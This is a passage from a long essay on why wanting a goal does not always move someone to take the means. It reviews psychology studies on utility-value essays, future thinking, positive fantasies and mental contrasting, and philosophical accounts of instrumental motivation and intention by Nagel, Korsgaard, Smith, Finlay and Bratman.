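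It is odd that the exercise helped these students in particular, because if motivation were expectancy multiplied by value, making science seem more valuable should do most for students who expect to succeed. Perhaps those who didn't expect to succeed had seen less use in science to begin with, so the exercise had more to change, or perhaps writing about the material made them more confident. The pattern is also not firmly established. A database of replications lists one attempt, from 2017, to repeat Hulleman and Harackiewicz's work, and classes its outcome as mixed. Among the psychology students in that attempt, the exercise again worked best for those at risk of doing badly.

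In *Closing Achievement Gaps With a Utility-Value Intervention*, Harackiewicz, Canning and colleagues (2016) moved to university science and tried to separate the effects of race and social class. According to *Student-Generated Connections to Chemistry Content to Enhance Interest in Introductory Chemistry*, students from underrepresented minorities who did the exercise earned grades 0.20 points higher on a four-point scale than similar students who did not. Among those who were also the first in their families to go to university, the difference was 0.51 points.

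*Utility-value intervention promotes persistence and diversity in STEM* (Asher, Harackiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial in almost exactly the student's situation. The trial randomly divided 2,505 students in an introductory chemistry course into two groups. At the start, 94 per cent of them planned to major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One group wrote three essays on what they were learning and why it was relevant to them, and the other wrote three control essays. Asher explains the reason for the trial in UW–Madison's *Students who see science in the real world are more likely to stick with STEM majors*: students arrive wanting to be doctors or engineers, but can start to feel disconnected from that goal as they spend long hours on tasks such as drawing diagrams of molecules.

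Two and a half years later, 74 per cent of those who had written about relevance were majoring in one of these subjects, compared with 70 per cent of the control group. The effect was small, but the exercise was only three essays. Among students from marginalised and underrepresented racial and ethnic groups, the figures were 69 and 55 per cent. A two-year follow-up of a similar exercise, in an introductory course leading to the biomedical sciences, did not find that it helped underrepresented students stay on more than others, so the larger benefit may depend on the course or the university.

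These essays changed behaviour, but it is less certain that they did so by making chemistry more appealing. Asher and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate change. For the underrepresented students, it pointed to stronger motivation to get a degree in these fields and more engagement with the assignments. The exercise may have worked partly by making students want the end more. Mediation analysis also can't rule out that something else caused both the motivation and the persistence.

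*Informative Utility Value Intervention* reports a direct test of whether students do better because they believe a subject serves their goals. Chemistry students were given assignments with concrete examples of how course topics related to their chosen careers. They thought chemistry more useful and did better in the final exam than students who did not get the assignments. But when the researchers modelled the two improvements together, they could not show that seeing chemistry as more useful had led to the better exam results. The assignments may have raised scores just by giving students more practice with the material.

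The results also seem to conflict with the finding that preschool children ate fewer carrots after hearing that carrots would help them read. Students who write their own reasons may persuade themselves, whereas a child who hears an adult's reasons may become suspicious. But this can explain only part of the difference, because teachers supplied the career examples. Fishbach and Woolley's proposal fits better. They suggest that another reason to act helps people who have too few, such as a student who can see no point in chemistry.

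Researchers have also studied purposes larger than a career or a grade. *MPOWER*, a study of a purpose programme for adolescents, cites work in which teenagers with a purpose got better grades and were more motivated at school, and in which wanting to contribute to something beyond oneself was associated with better self-regulation in schoolwork. Most of these studies compare teenagers with and without a purpose, so they don't show whether the purpose improved the studying or whether pupils who already study well find it easier to form one.

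### Imagining the future vividly

In Salamon's second technique, people picture a result until they want it. Psychologists have studied a similar technique called episodic future thinking, in which a person imagines herself in a particular future event in as much detail as she can. They then usually test whether she is more willing to wait for a larger sum of money.

People are generally more willing to wait for a reward when they imagine future events. In *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018), 160 people imagined either future events or events from the recent past, and those who imagined the future discounted delayed money less. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) found that 44 teenagers aged 13 to 16 made less impulsive choices on trials that included imagining the future than on control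 trials. The effect was modest, with a d_z (the average change divided by its standard deviation) of 0.44. *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, April 2026) describes the technique as a reliable way to reduce discounting.

The size of the effect varies between studies. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, suspect that this is partly due to the control tasks, because recalling last week can lead people to think about next week. Vivid imagery is probably not enough by itself. In three experiments, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, asked people to recall past events instead, which lowered discounting in some comparisons but not others.

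These experiments change how much a future reward is worth to someone now. They don't test whether she believes more firmly that a step leads to the reward, and the choices require no work, since the larger sum arrives whatever she does in the meantime. If imagining her graduation made the student more patient about money, she might start her chemistry earlier, but probably not by much, because discounting only weakly predicted procrastination among Zhang and Ma's students.

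### Why picturing success can reduce effort

When a reward does require work, picturing it can reduce the effort people put in. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) cites earlier findings that people who had more positive fantasies about a desired future did less to bring it about. Students who daydreamed happily about a crush were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. People with more positive fantasies also applied for fewer jobs and studied less for an exam.

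Those people may have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran four experiments in which they assigned the fantasies themselves. In the first, 164 female students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Some went on imagining how good they looked and how much everyone admired them, and the others questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. The researchers measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after a heartbeat, which rises when the body prepares for effort. It fell by an average of 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the students who kept up the positive fantasy and rose by 0.2 in those who questioned it.

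This difference is small, and the second group had the harder task of switching from pleasant thoughts to unpleasant ones. In the next experiment, each of 50 students therefore had only one kind of fantasy, about a $200 prize for an essay they believed they were about to write. Those who imagined winning it and everything going well felt less energetic than those who imagined problems (2.18 against 2.75 on a five-point scale). Imagining problems may have energized the second group, so the third experiment compared imagining an ideal coming week with daydreaming freely about the week. Students who imagined the ideal week again felt less energetic (2.27 against 3.00).

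A week later, the same students also said they had coped less well. This is the only one of the four results that concerns what people did outside the laboratory, and it is weak. Nine of the 49 students had dropped out, the rest judged their own week, and the difference was only on the edge of statistical significance. The published averages, 5.74 and 6.57, are also hard to reconcile with the seven-point scales the paper describes. For the second group's scores to average 6.57 and vary as widely as reported, nearly everyone in it would have had to give the best possible answer to all seven questions while a few gave very poor ones.

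In the last experiment, 80 students ate dry, salty crackers. Half of them then drank as much water as they liked and half stayed thirsty. Each student read a short scene and imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a glass of iced water. Among those who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.1 millimetres after the exam scene and 1.6 after the water scene. Among the thirsty students, it fell by 4.5 after the water scene and did not change on average after the exam scene. Blood pressure fell most when the scene satisfied something the students wanted at that moment, which we wouldn't expect if pleasant daydreams simply relaxed people.

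Kappes and Oettingen say this happens because a fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance. Someone with an exam ahead normally expects to exert herself, and her body gets ready. In an idealised fantasy she already has the grade and got it easily, so she has nothing to get ready for and relaxes as she would after a real success. The experiments show a change in feeling and bodily readiness, but none measured how long people worked or whether they still believed the work was necessary.

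Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) contrast these findings with the common self-help advice that thinking positively about a desired event will energise people to pursue it. The findings also cast some doubt on Salamon's technique, which involves picturing an accomplishment and its rewards. Her technique differs in that people picture something they can finish in one session, and stop once they feel an urge. But the essay prize was also close at hand, and picturing it still left people less energetic. A student who imagined understanding the whole chapter might feel pleased but no more inclined to read it.

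This doesn't have to conflict with the experiments on imagining the future. Picturing a reward may make it seem more valuable and also make the work seem less necessary. When a person only has to choose the larger payment, only the first effect matters. Kappes and Oettingen mention a 1982 study in which imagining a scene made people more likely to return a prepaid postcard or accept a free trial of cable television. Both take almost no effort, unlike studying chemistry.

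The fantasy research also raises a possible problem for CFAR's proposal that each step should feel like the end. If opening the book gave the student the satisfaction of being a doctor, she might have little reason to keep reading. CFAR's paycheck example avoids this because the paycheck's owner feels progress at each step, but doesn't feel that she has the money until she has been to the bank. A useful felt link would have to make the chapter attractive as a way to become a doctor without giving the student the satisfaction of being one in advance.

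### Mental contrasting

Gabriele Oettingen devised a procedure called mental contrasting, in which a person first imagines the future she wants and then the main obstacle in her present situation. *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* describes the desired future as the background against which people picture the obstacle. Imagining the future gives the person a reason to care about the obstacle, and imagining the obstacle removes the impression that she has already succeeded.

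The student might picture telling her mother that she has a place at medical school, then look for what stands in the way tonight. A vague answer such as "lack of time" wouldn't help, since she is free all evening. Suppose she finds that she is afraid of not understanding the second page. Her fantasy left this fear out, and while she was only avoiding the book, the fear was a reason to keep it shut. After contrasting the fantasy with the fear, she sees the fear as an obstacle to studying medicine that she could deal with by reading the page.

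*The Self-Regulation of Conformity* reports that mental contrasting helps people notice obstacles and changes the implicit meaning of their present situation, so that they see it as something to overcome. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, which covers a version with added if-then plans, says that contrasting can also strengthen unconscious associations between the desired future and present reality. Of the exercises tested so far, contrasting comes nearest to creating a felt link. This link differs from CFAR's because the student can feel that she has to get through the chapter even if it feels nothing like medicine and isn't pleasant.

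*The Addict in Us all* explains the effect by how active a goal is in someone's mind, rather than by a change in meaning. How active it is depends on the value she sees in it, how likely she thinks she is to reach it, and how much more effort she thinks it will take. On this explanation, the fantasy would remind the student of the value and the obstacle would remind her of the effort. Mental contrasting would then give a goal she has chosen enough strength to compete with temptation, and it would act on the career as a whole rather than on chemistry in particular.

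Reviews credit mental contrasting with improving effort and performance in many areas, for both short-term and long-term goals. Much of this work comes from Oettingen and her collaborators, so independent trials would be especially useful. The procedure appears to change behaviour and bodily energy. It makes people act on the expectations they already have, and isn't supposed to make them more optimistic. In a study that began with 63 students, Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that contrasting closely tied people's commitment to a goal to how likely they thought they were to succeed. People with high expectations commit fully, and people with low ones postpone the goal or give it up.

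If the student believes she can pass chemistry, contrasting should help her start. If she thinks she can't, it should make her less willing to study and might lead her to drop medicine. That could be sensible if her doubts are well founded, but harmful if they come from a single bad evening with the book. Writing about usefulness seems to work the other way, since Hulleman and Harackiewicz saw gains among students who expected to do badly. A tutor would therefore need to know how likely she thinks she is to pass before choosing between the two exercises.

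## Whether a desire for the end is enough to move someone to the means

Mental contrasting and essays about usefulness are meant to strengthen a weak connection between an end and its means. Philosophers have asked how the connection works in people who have no trouble with it, such as the man who picks up his car keys because he wants chocolate. In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel (1970) argues that reason requires people to care about one another, and part of his case concerns a thirsty person at a vending machine. He finds it easy to see why thirst would move her to drink, but puzzling that it should also move her "to put a coin in a slot". She needs to know about money and vending machines, but we still have to explain how that knowledge combines with her thirst to produce the action.

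If wanting an end automatically motivates someone to pursue the means, the student's closed book suggests that she doesn't want to be a doctor, or that something else counteracts that desire. But if motivation for the means requires something more than wanting the end, she could want the career as much as anyone and still not be moved to study.

### Three simple answers

Finlay's *Motivation to the Means*, a defence of Hume's view of desire, begins with three possible explanations of why someone who wants a drink, and believes that inserting a coin will get her one, inserts the coin. The first is that her desire for the drink moves her directly, because human psychology happens to work that way. The second is that the desire and the belief produce a new desire to insert the coin, which then moves her. The third is that she also has a standing desire to take the means to whatever she wants,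 which natural selection would have favoured.

Each of the three answers suggests a different reason the student's book stays closed. Her wish to be a doctor may not affect what she does tonight, it may not produce a desire to read, or her standing desire to take the means to her ends may be weak. The last is the least likely, because she would then have trouble with means of every kind, including getting her car keys. Appealing to a standing desire also seems to postpone Nagel's question, because reading would be a means to satisfying that desire too, and we would still have to ask how the desire moves her to read.

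Finlay thinks the details missing from these answers are for cognitive scientists to work out. Nagel and another philosopher, Christine Korsgaard, think a complete account of the psychology would still leave something out.

### The rationalist objection

Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, hold that all motivation comes from desires and aversions. Rationalists such as Nagel and Korsgaard think that recognising a reason can also move people.

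Nagel compares ordinary behaviour with deranged behaviour. Suppose a student wants to pass an exam and believes that reading will help, and this desire and belief make them feel driven to pour tea over the book. A scientist might discover exactly how the desire and belief cause this, but pouring the tea would still make no sense as a response to them. Nagel concludes that a causal mechanism also can't be what makes it sensible to put a coin in a vending machine when you want a drink, since a mechanism could just as well have connected the same desire and belief to something absurd. A satisfactory explanation has to account for the difference between the sensible response and the absurd one.

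A Humean might answer that a person's reason for acting is simply a desire and a belief together, an idea that Donald Davidson pioneered and Michael Smith developed. Finlay thinks this answer confuses two senses of "reason". Metal fatigue may be the reason why a plane crashed, but it doesn't count in favour of crashing. When the student reads because the exam requires it, she sees something in favour of reading and responds to it. Finlay accepts that people can do this and that Humeans have to explain it.

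In 1986 Korsgaard described a being who can work out which actions would bring about her ends but feels no motivation to do them. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains how this counts against Hume, who thought an action could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief. If someone has no false beliefs and still doesn't take the means to her end, Hume has to conclude that she doesn't want the end or that she wants something else more. Korsgaard thinks there is a third possibility, which she calls true irrationality, in which the person wants the end and knows of an obvious, available means but isn't moved to take it.

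Korsgaard expects these failures to have causes, such as rage, grief, distraction, depression or illness. She compares them with failures of logic. A tired student might know that every exam question comes from chapter seven and that she hasn't read chapter seven, but not conclude that she is unprepared. The conclusion is still justified, even though she doesn't draw it. Similarly, a student who doesn't feel moved to read may still have a good reason to read.

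Russell objects that Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people but not how they succeed. When a reason does move someone, she tells us only that the person is rational. He compares this to explaining that an object didn't catch fire because it was damp, without explaining how flames make dry things burn. He adds that the comparison with logic is weakest where it matters most, because believing a conclusion doesn't require anyone to move. Russell is mainly objecting to the claim that reason can move people without help from their desires. His objection has less force for means, because Korsgaard accepts that the motivation for a means can come from the desire for the end.

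In her later paper *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008), Korsgaard argues that rationalists can't explain how the principle of taking the means to one's ends moves anyone, while empiricists can't explain how it guides anyone. She bases the principle on autonomy, people's capacity to govern themselves. She also argues that reason couldn't require people to take means unless it required them to have certain ends.

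Nagel also argues that a belief could move someone without an earlier desire. If a man saves money because he thinks it will make him happier in old age, we can say that he wants to be happy in old age. But Nagel thinks this may follow just from the fact that he saves for that reason, in which case the desire need not have helped to cause the saving. Pigden replies in *A Niggle at Nagel* that this defeats at most one poor argument for Hume's view, and doesn't show that people can act on a belief about means without a desire that is also a cause. The reply seems right, because something can follow from a fact and still be its cause, as when a woman's sunburn implies that the sun has shone on her.

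### Smith's rational disposition

Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, tries to combine a Humean view of motivation with a requirement of reason. In his example, a man wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy that painting. None of his beliefs has to be false, yet he seems grossly irrational. He resembles someone who believes p, believes that if p is true then q is true, and still doesn't believe q. Smith therefore proposes a rule:

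If A desires to do X and believes that he can do X by doing Y, then he ought to desire to do Y.

Following the rule requires a disposition to form new desires out of old desires and beliefs. The man has the desire and the belief, but the disposition hasn't worked. Rage or distraction might have interfered with it. Smith at first doubted that someone could lack the disposition altogether, with nothing interfering, but a passage from Kant that Korsgaard quotes changed his mind. It describes a human being who can reason about what is true but not about what to do.

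Smith points out in a footnote that the rule demands too much. He wants money and believes he could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he isn't irrational for having no desire to kill her. His other desires take some courses of action "off the agenda". A more careful rule would have to make the desire for a means depend on everything else the person wants.

Smith denies that a belief can itself be a motive. We have reason to change a belief that doesn't match the world, but when the world doesn't match a goal, we have reason to change the world instead. Having a motive means having a goal, so a motive has to be a desire. The student's belief about chemistry can therefore direct her desire to be a doctor towards the book, but it can't motivate her without that desire.

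In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Smith (2004) describes the requirement as coherence between what a person wants for its own sake and what she believes about means. On this later view, a desire for the means consists of the desire for the end and the belief about the means, suitably related, and is not a further desire. A student could therefore want to be a doctor and believe that doctors need chemistry, but fail to put the two together because she is tired or the route from one to the other is long. This seems less likely to explain the student at nine o'clock, who has just told a friend that the exam matters.

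### Hume and Davidson

Hume wrote that the only passion strong enough to control the love of gain is the love of gain itself, "by an alteration of its direction". A greedy man might want to seize his neighbour's goods. After a moment's thought, he sees that he will get richer if everyone leaves other people's property alone, and the same greed now leads him to restrain himself. He needs no separate desire for restraint or for taking the means to his ends. Hume adds that the least reflection must produce this change, though Finlay points out that Hume doesn't explain why.

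Davidson's view also leaves no gap between wanting an end and being moved to the means, but for a different reason. He held that a person acts for a reason when she favours actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing, under some description, is an action of that kind. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. These are three descriptions of one action, the movement of his finger. Since flipping the switch was turning on the light, the man's desire to turn on the light did not have to lead him to a separate action.

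Davidson's account works only when the means and the end are the same action. Many people want things that aren't actions, such as for the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series or for their children to be happy. Davidson suggested that a man who wants a watch in a shop window really wants to buy it. But Finlay points out that wanting an object usually means wanting to own it, since someone who wants a car won't be willing to give it away as soon as he has bought it. Buying only brings about the ownership. Similarly, reading a chapter is not being a doctor, however we describe it. The account suits the soup-kitchen volunteer better, because her cooking and serving come close to being the feeding she wants to do.

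### Finlay's argument

Finlay tries to extend the idea to means that only cause their ends. He starts from a view of desire that he thinks Nagel and Korsgaard share. His reason is that they ask how thirst moves someone to use a coin but not how it moves her to drink.

1. To desire an end is, at least in part, to have motivation towards it.
2. This can't always be motivation to do the end, because many ends, such as one's children being happy, aren't things a person can do.
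3. It must therefore be motivation towards making the end come about.
4. To believe that an action is a means to an end is to believe that it would make the end come about or help to do so.
5. Motivation towards an end is therefore motivation towards what one believes to be the means to it.

If the argument works, no further link is needed between an end and its means, because a person who wants the end is already motivated to take the means. Nagel's deranged cases then couldn't be cases of desire. If a student's supposed wish to pass led her only to pour tea on the book, and gave her no tendency to do what she thought would help, she wouldn't want to pass.

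It still seems possible to want a drink without being motivated to push metal discs into a slot. Finlay replies that what motivates a person depends on how she thinks of the action. If we asked her at the machine what she was doing, she would probably say she was getting a drink. A rationalist might also object that the desire needs help from a belief. Finlay answers that even drinking requires a belief, because a person has to believe there is liquid in her mouth before she can swallow a drink. A desire that worked without any beliefs would be more like a reflex.

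The second half of Finlay's paper explains what it is to be motivated without acting. Finlay describes Jason, who is in love with his brother's wife, Libby. Jason never flirts with her or tries to damage the marriage, and no one else could ever find out how he feels. If wanting something requires motivation, we need to know what Jason's motivation consists of.

Finlay argues that actively desiring an end consists of mental activity that helps to bring the end about, or at least keeps it possible. The activity closest to action is the act of will that begins a movement. Forming an intention, working out the best means, and considering whether an end would fit with one's other plans come earlier. Jason may get no further than protecting the end. When he thinks about a job abroad, it may briefly occur to him that he would be far from Libby, though he recoils from the thought. The most basic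 form is looking for a means at all, which people may do automatically even when they know there is none. According to Finlay, someone who does none of this does not actively desire the end, although he may still be disposed to desire it at other times.

If the desire is the mental activity, it's hard to see how it could cause that activity. Finlay replies that an explanation doesn't have to name a cause. For example, we learn something when we hear that a death was suicide. Finlay also describes a desire as a process in which earlier steps cause later ones, as when finding a means leads a person to intend it, and leaves the question of what begins the process to psychology and neuroscience.

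The argument depends on its first step. Other philosophers identify desire with a feeling such as pleasure at the thought of the end, a judgement that the end is good, a disposition to behave in certain ways, or the end's role as a reward that reinforces behaviour. Finlay finds none of these convincing, because he thinks a person could have any of them without being motivated and without wanting the thing. But he offers this as an intuition and doesn't examine the alternatives in detail. The dopamine-depleted rats, which enjoyed sweet tastes but never went after food, give us some reason to separate desire from pleasure, but not from judgement, because rats can't tell us what they think best.

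### Listlessness and depression

Depression is a hard case for Finlay. Suppose a depressed man says he wants to recover and knows that phoning a clinic would help. He has the number, he isn't afraid of the call, and there is nothing he would rather do, but he doesn't phone. Korsgaard can say that he wants to recover but that his depression stops this desire from moving him to phone. For Finlay, the man does want to recover if he is taking mental steps towards it, such as considering what he would say to the clinic or deciding to call after lunch. If he takes no such steps, he has no active desire to recover.

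The man might disagree, saying that he does want to recover and that his trouble is that wanting it makes no difference to what he thinks about or does. Finlay could reply that the man is expressing a judgement that recovery would be good, or remembering a desire he used to have. That may be true of some depressed people, but the argument's only ground for saying so is its account of desire, which is what the case calls into question.

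A different difficulty arises if the man keeps deciding to phone after lunch. Finlay describes the pursuit of an end as progressive. Looking for a means counts as seeking an end if a person doesn't yet know how to reach it. Once she has found a satisfactory means, she is still seeking the end only if she does something to get closer to it. A desire therefore leads naturally to action, provided there are "no inhibiting or competing motives". The man has a satisfactory means and, as we have described him, no competing motive. To explain his delay, Finlay would have to say that he has a hidden one, such as dread of the effort, or that his desire is fading.

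Exhaustion might be a better explanation, but it isn't a motive. If Finlay accepts that exhaustion can stop a desire from having its usual effect, he comes close to agreeing with Korsgaard that something can block motivation from carrying over from an end to its means. They would still disagree about whether the motivation comes from the desire alone or also from a capacity to respond to reasons.

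Finlay can explain the student's evening more easily. Between eight and nine she may look at the clock, decide to start at half past, and wonder whether a summary would do instead of the chapter. Finlay would count all of this as motivation towards becoming a doctor. On his account, her wish for the career has affected how she thinks about chemistry without getting her to open the book.

### Intentions and beliefs about worth

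The philosopher David Chan has argued that we don't need the idea of a desire for a means. He calls this an extrinsic desire, meaning a desire for something because it seems likely to secure something else one desires. He argues that extrinsic desires have no motivational role of their own, and that intentions better explain how people carry out means. On this view, the student can say "I don't want to read this chapter, but I'm going to" without contradicting herself, because she wants the career and intends to do the reading. If she doesn't read it, we should ask whether she formed the intention and what happened to it, rather than look for a missing desire to read.

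Finlay agrees that a person can do something for an end without desiring to do it. But there are means that nobody can intend. The student might hope that the examiner will be lenient, and want this only because it would help her pass. She can't intend it, because the examiner's mood isn't up to her. Smith makes the related point that only some beliefs about means concern things the person could do. Chan could call her attitude a hope, but it looks very much like a desire for a means. Chan's proposal is more convincing for steps she can take herself.

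The philosopher Christian Miller argues that a desire for the end and a belief about the means are not enough to explain how people reason about what to do. He adds a belief that the end is desirable. Suppose a second student wants to become a doctor only to outdo her cousin, and thinks this a petty ambition that isn't worth satisfying. She has the desire and knows the means, but she might not start from that desire when she plans her evening. A depressed person who no longer sees anything good in recovering might be in a similar position. The first student does think medicine is worthwhile, so she already has the belief that Miller adds.

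O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, argues that a person's reasons for wanting an end help to determine what counts as a means to it. Cheating in chemistry could be a means to becoming a doctor for a student who only wants the job, but not for one who wants to be a good doctor. On this view, we can't settle which steps lead to a student's goal without knowing why she wants it.

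### How much motivation the means must have

Most of these arguments are about whether a desire for an end gives someone any motivation to take the means, not how much. A student with a very faint desire to read would satisfy Smith's 1988 rule. Korsgaard's imaginary being has no motivation for means, so that example doesn't help us decide how much a rational person would have.

Motivation towards a means is plausibly as strong as motivation towards the end if there is only one means and it is certain, immediate and easy, like the light switch. Hume's account might seem to imply that this is true of every means, since the same passion has merely changed direction. But it is much less plausible for the student, whose career depends on hundreds of evenings of work. She isn't irrational if she cares less about any one of them than about becoming a doctor. Finlay's argument doesn't imply equal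 strength either. He concludes that motivation towards an end is motivation towards the means to it, which leaves open how strongly it favours any particular means.

Smith has suggested that people can multiply the strength of a desire by their confidence in the means, much as expectancy theories do. This calculation needs a correction when the end might come about anyway. Suppose the student's desire to be a doctor has a strength of 100, and tonight's reading would raise her chance of becoming one from 49 to 51 per cent. Multiplying 100 by 0.51 gives 51, but she would have 49 of that without reading. Only the difference, 2, counts in favour of reading tonight. If her dislike of the reading is stronger than that, she could skip it without any failure of desire or reason. But if twenty-five such evenings each added two percentage points, skipping them all would lower her chance of becoming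 a doctor by 50 percentage points.

Other ends can reduce the motivation further. Finlay imagines wanting a soda when his only coins are prized commemorative quarters. He keeps the coins, and his desire for the soda may only make him watch for another way to get one. In *Against All Reason*, Finlay gives a more extreme case of someone who values world peace but believes that the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. She shouldn't do it, and it would be unreasonable to demand that she stop valuing peace. Philosophers could disagree about whether she must have a very weak desire for the slaughter or none at all, but either way, she can care deeply about an end and have almost no motivation to pursue the only means to it.

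Being moved at all is therefore different from being moved enough to act. The man with the commemorative quarters has some motivation to use the machine but not enough to give up his coins, and there is nothing wrong with him. An answer to Nagel's question would explain why thirst gives him any motivation to use the machine, but we couldn't tell from it whether he will. The student has at least some motivation to study, because she sat down at eight to do it, but not enough to open the book.

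No amount of motivation guarantees that the means will be pleasant. In Finlay's account, a person can be motivated towards a means simply by planning or deciding to do it, and still dislike it the whole time. If the desire for the end is enough to move the student to read, it can do so even if she feels no link between chemistry and medicine. She may also be under more pressure to read if she has decided to become a doctor than if she merely wants to be one, because a decision commits her to something, while a desire may be only an idle wish.

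## Whether a goal can be held without being pursued

People use the word "goal" for several states of mind, and only some of them are compatible with doing nothing. Suppose a student who has decided to become a doctor goes a month without opening a chemistry book. If it is July and her course starts in September, nobody would doubt that she has the goal, but they might if her exam were tomorrow.

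### Wishes, desires, intentions and avowals

To wish for something is to like the idea of it without being ready to bring it about. People can wish for things they know are impossible, such as having been born in another century. A desire involves some tendency to act. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the "primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", though a person may never act on a desire if she always has stronger ones. An intention is a commitment to act that settles what to do. An avowed goal is one that a person tells others or herself she has. She may be reporting a wish, a desire or an intention, or what she says may be untrue.

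On Chan's view, the student can intend to read without any desire to read. But most philosophers of action hold that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). They would say that a reluctant student has no appetite for reading but is still motivated to do it.

In 1987, Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of what intentions do. A desire may influence what someone does, whereas an intention normally controls it. If the student intends to start reading at eight, and at eight she still intends to and is able to, she will start or at least try. An intention also affects her thinking before she acts. Once she intends to take the exam in May, she stops debating whether to take it, begins working out which chapters to read, and turns down a trip that would clash with it. If she merely wanted to take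 the exam, she could want the trip just as much and not decide between them.

Bratman thinks people need such commitments because they often have no time to deliberate when they must act, and because long projects require them to rely on what they and other people will do later. People usually start with an incomplete plan and fill in the details over time. The student can intend to go to medical school before she knows which one.

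### Kant's principle and means-end coherence

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. By willing, Kant meant more than wishing. His qualification about reason allows that someone can will an end but fail to will the means because reason doesn't fully control him.

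Philosophers now usually state the principle in terms of intention and belief. A person is means-end incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. Each part of the definition rules out cases in which someone can reasonably fail to intend a means to her end.

A person who intends an end has to intend a particular means only if that means is necessary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person who intends to go to Alaska doesn't have to intend to fly there, because she may prefer to go by sea.

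A person who intends an end has to intend a means to it only if her intending it is also necessary. John Broome imagines someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to wake at six to do so. His neighbour's donkey brays and wakes him at six every morning, so he doesn't need to intend to wake up. This restriction also covers things people do deliberately. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth has to intend to use her instruments. She may also know that she will have to cause pain, but she doesn't have to intend the pain, since she will remove the tooth without intending to hurt anyone.

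Finally, she must need the intention now. A beginning doctoral student intends to earn her degree and knows that she will eventually have to submit the final paperwork. She may not yet intend to submit it, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the dissertation is finished. Joseph Raz concludes from restrictions like these that people may rarely have the opportunity to be incoherent.

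The chemistry student may not be incoherent either. She needs to read the book before the exam, but she could read tonight's chapter tomorrow. If she believes this, she can intend to pass without intending to read tonight. The same may be true tomorrow, and she could go on like this, coherent every evening, until there was too little time left. Coherence requires her to intend to do enough reading, but it doesn't settle which evening she should begin.

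A person can also become coherent by giving up the end. White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, describes Carla, who is determined to destroy Ralph's reputation but keeps passing up chances to do it. She is irrational in a way, but she should abandon the plan, not start spreading rumours. White argues that intending an end doesn't by itself create a reason to take the means. Otherwise, a man who decided for no reason to rotate his square bathroom tiles by 90 degrees would have a reason to tear them up. So even if the student is incoherent, it doesn't follow that she ought to study. That depends on whether she has good reason to become a doctor.

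### The squirrel house

By 1978 Davidson had noticed that his account of acting for a reason left out people who intend to do something but haven't begun. His example was a man who intends to build a squirrel house. The man may never have deliberated about it or made a decision, and he may never do anything to get one built. Davidson called this pure intending, and most philosophers since have accepted that an intention is a state of mind a person can be in without acting.

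Others think that anyone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. Michael Thompson points out that we say "He is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before the man has done anything about it. George Wilson denies that pure intending exists, because someone who intends to do something later is at least keeping track of opportunities or biding his time. But some plans, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock, need no preparation. If intending to blink already counts as being on the way to blinking, "on the way" means little more than "intending".

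Wilson's view is more plausible if it concerns dispositions. The man with the squirrel house may do nothing for years because he never comes across suitable wood. But suppose he is offered the wood and a free weekend, remembers his plan, hasn't changed his mind, and still doesn't consider building the house. If this happened every time, it would be hard to say what made his state an intention rather than a wish.

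### Whether having a goal is the same as intending it

Bratman's example of a video game suggests that goals don't have to meet the same standards as plans, and so that not every goal is an intention. A player with a gun in each hand wins by hitting either of two targets. Hitting one ends the game, so he knows he can't hit both, but he has a better chance of winning if he shoots at both. It seems reasonable for him to have the goal of hitting the first target and the goal of hitting the second. But Bratman thinks it would be irrational to intend two things one knows to be incompatible. He concludes that the player intends only to try to hit each target, and that his attitude to hitting them is a "guiding desire".

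Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies states that resemble intention. He would call the guiding desire an intention and accept that people sometimes have good reason to intend incompatible things. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, suggests a rule that someone who agrees with McCann could accept. Under this rule, it is irrational to intend two things if you believe that *intending* one would prevent the other. The player doesn't break the rule, because he isn't a good enough shot to think that intending to hit one target ensures that he will.

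A student who applied to both medical school and law school, knowing she could attend only one, would be in the player's position. Bratman would say she has two goals but doesn't yet intend to enter either profession, while McCann would say she intends both. They would agree about everything she does, so the dispute is partly about how to use the word "intend". The dispute matters more when a person doubts she will succeed. Suppose someone believes she can arrive on time only by stealing her neighbour's car, which she refuses to do, though there is a very small chance she could make it by bicycle. She might have the goal of arriving on time without intending to, and so avoid the charge of incoherence.

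### Six reasons for doing nothing

To find out whether someone who does nothing really has a goal, we can ask what she would do if the obstacle were removed.

The simplest obstacle to pursuing a goal is not knowing how. A woman whose father has an illness with no known treatment can do nothing to cure him except look for one. If she heard about a promising drug trial and phoned the hospital the same day, that would be good evidence that she already had the goal of curing him.

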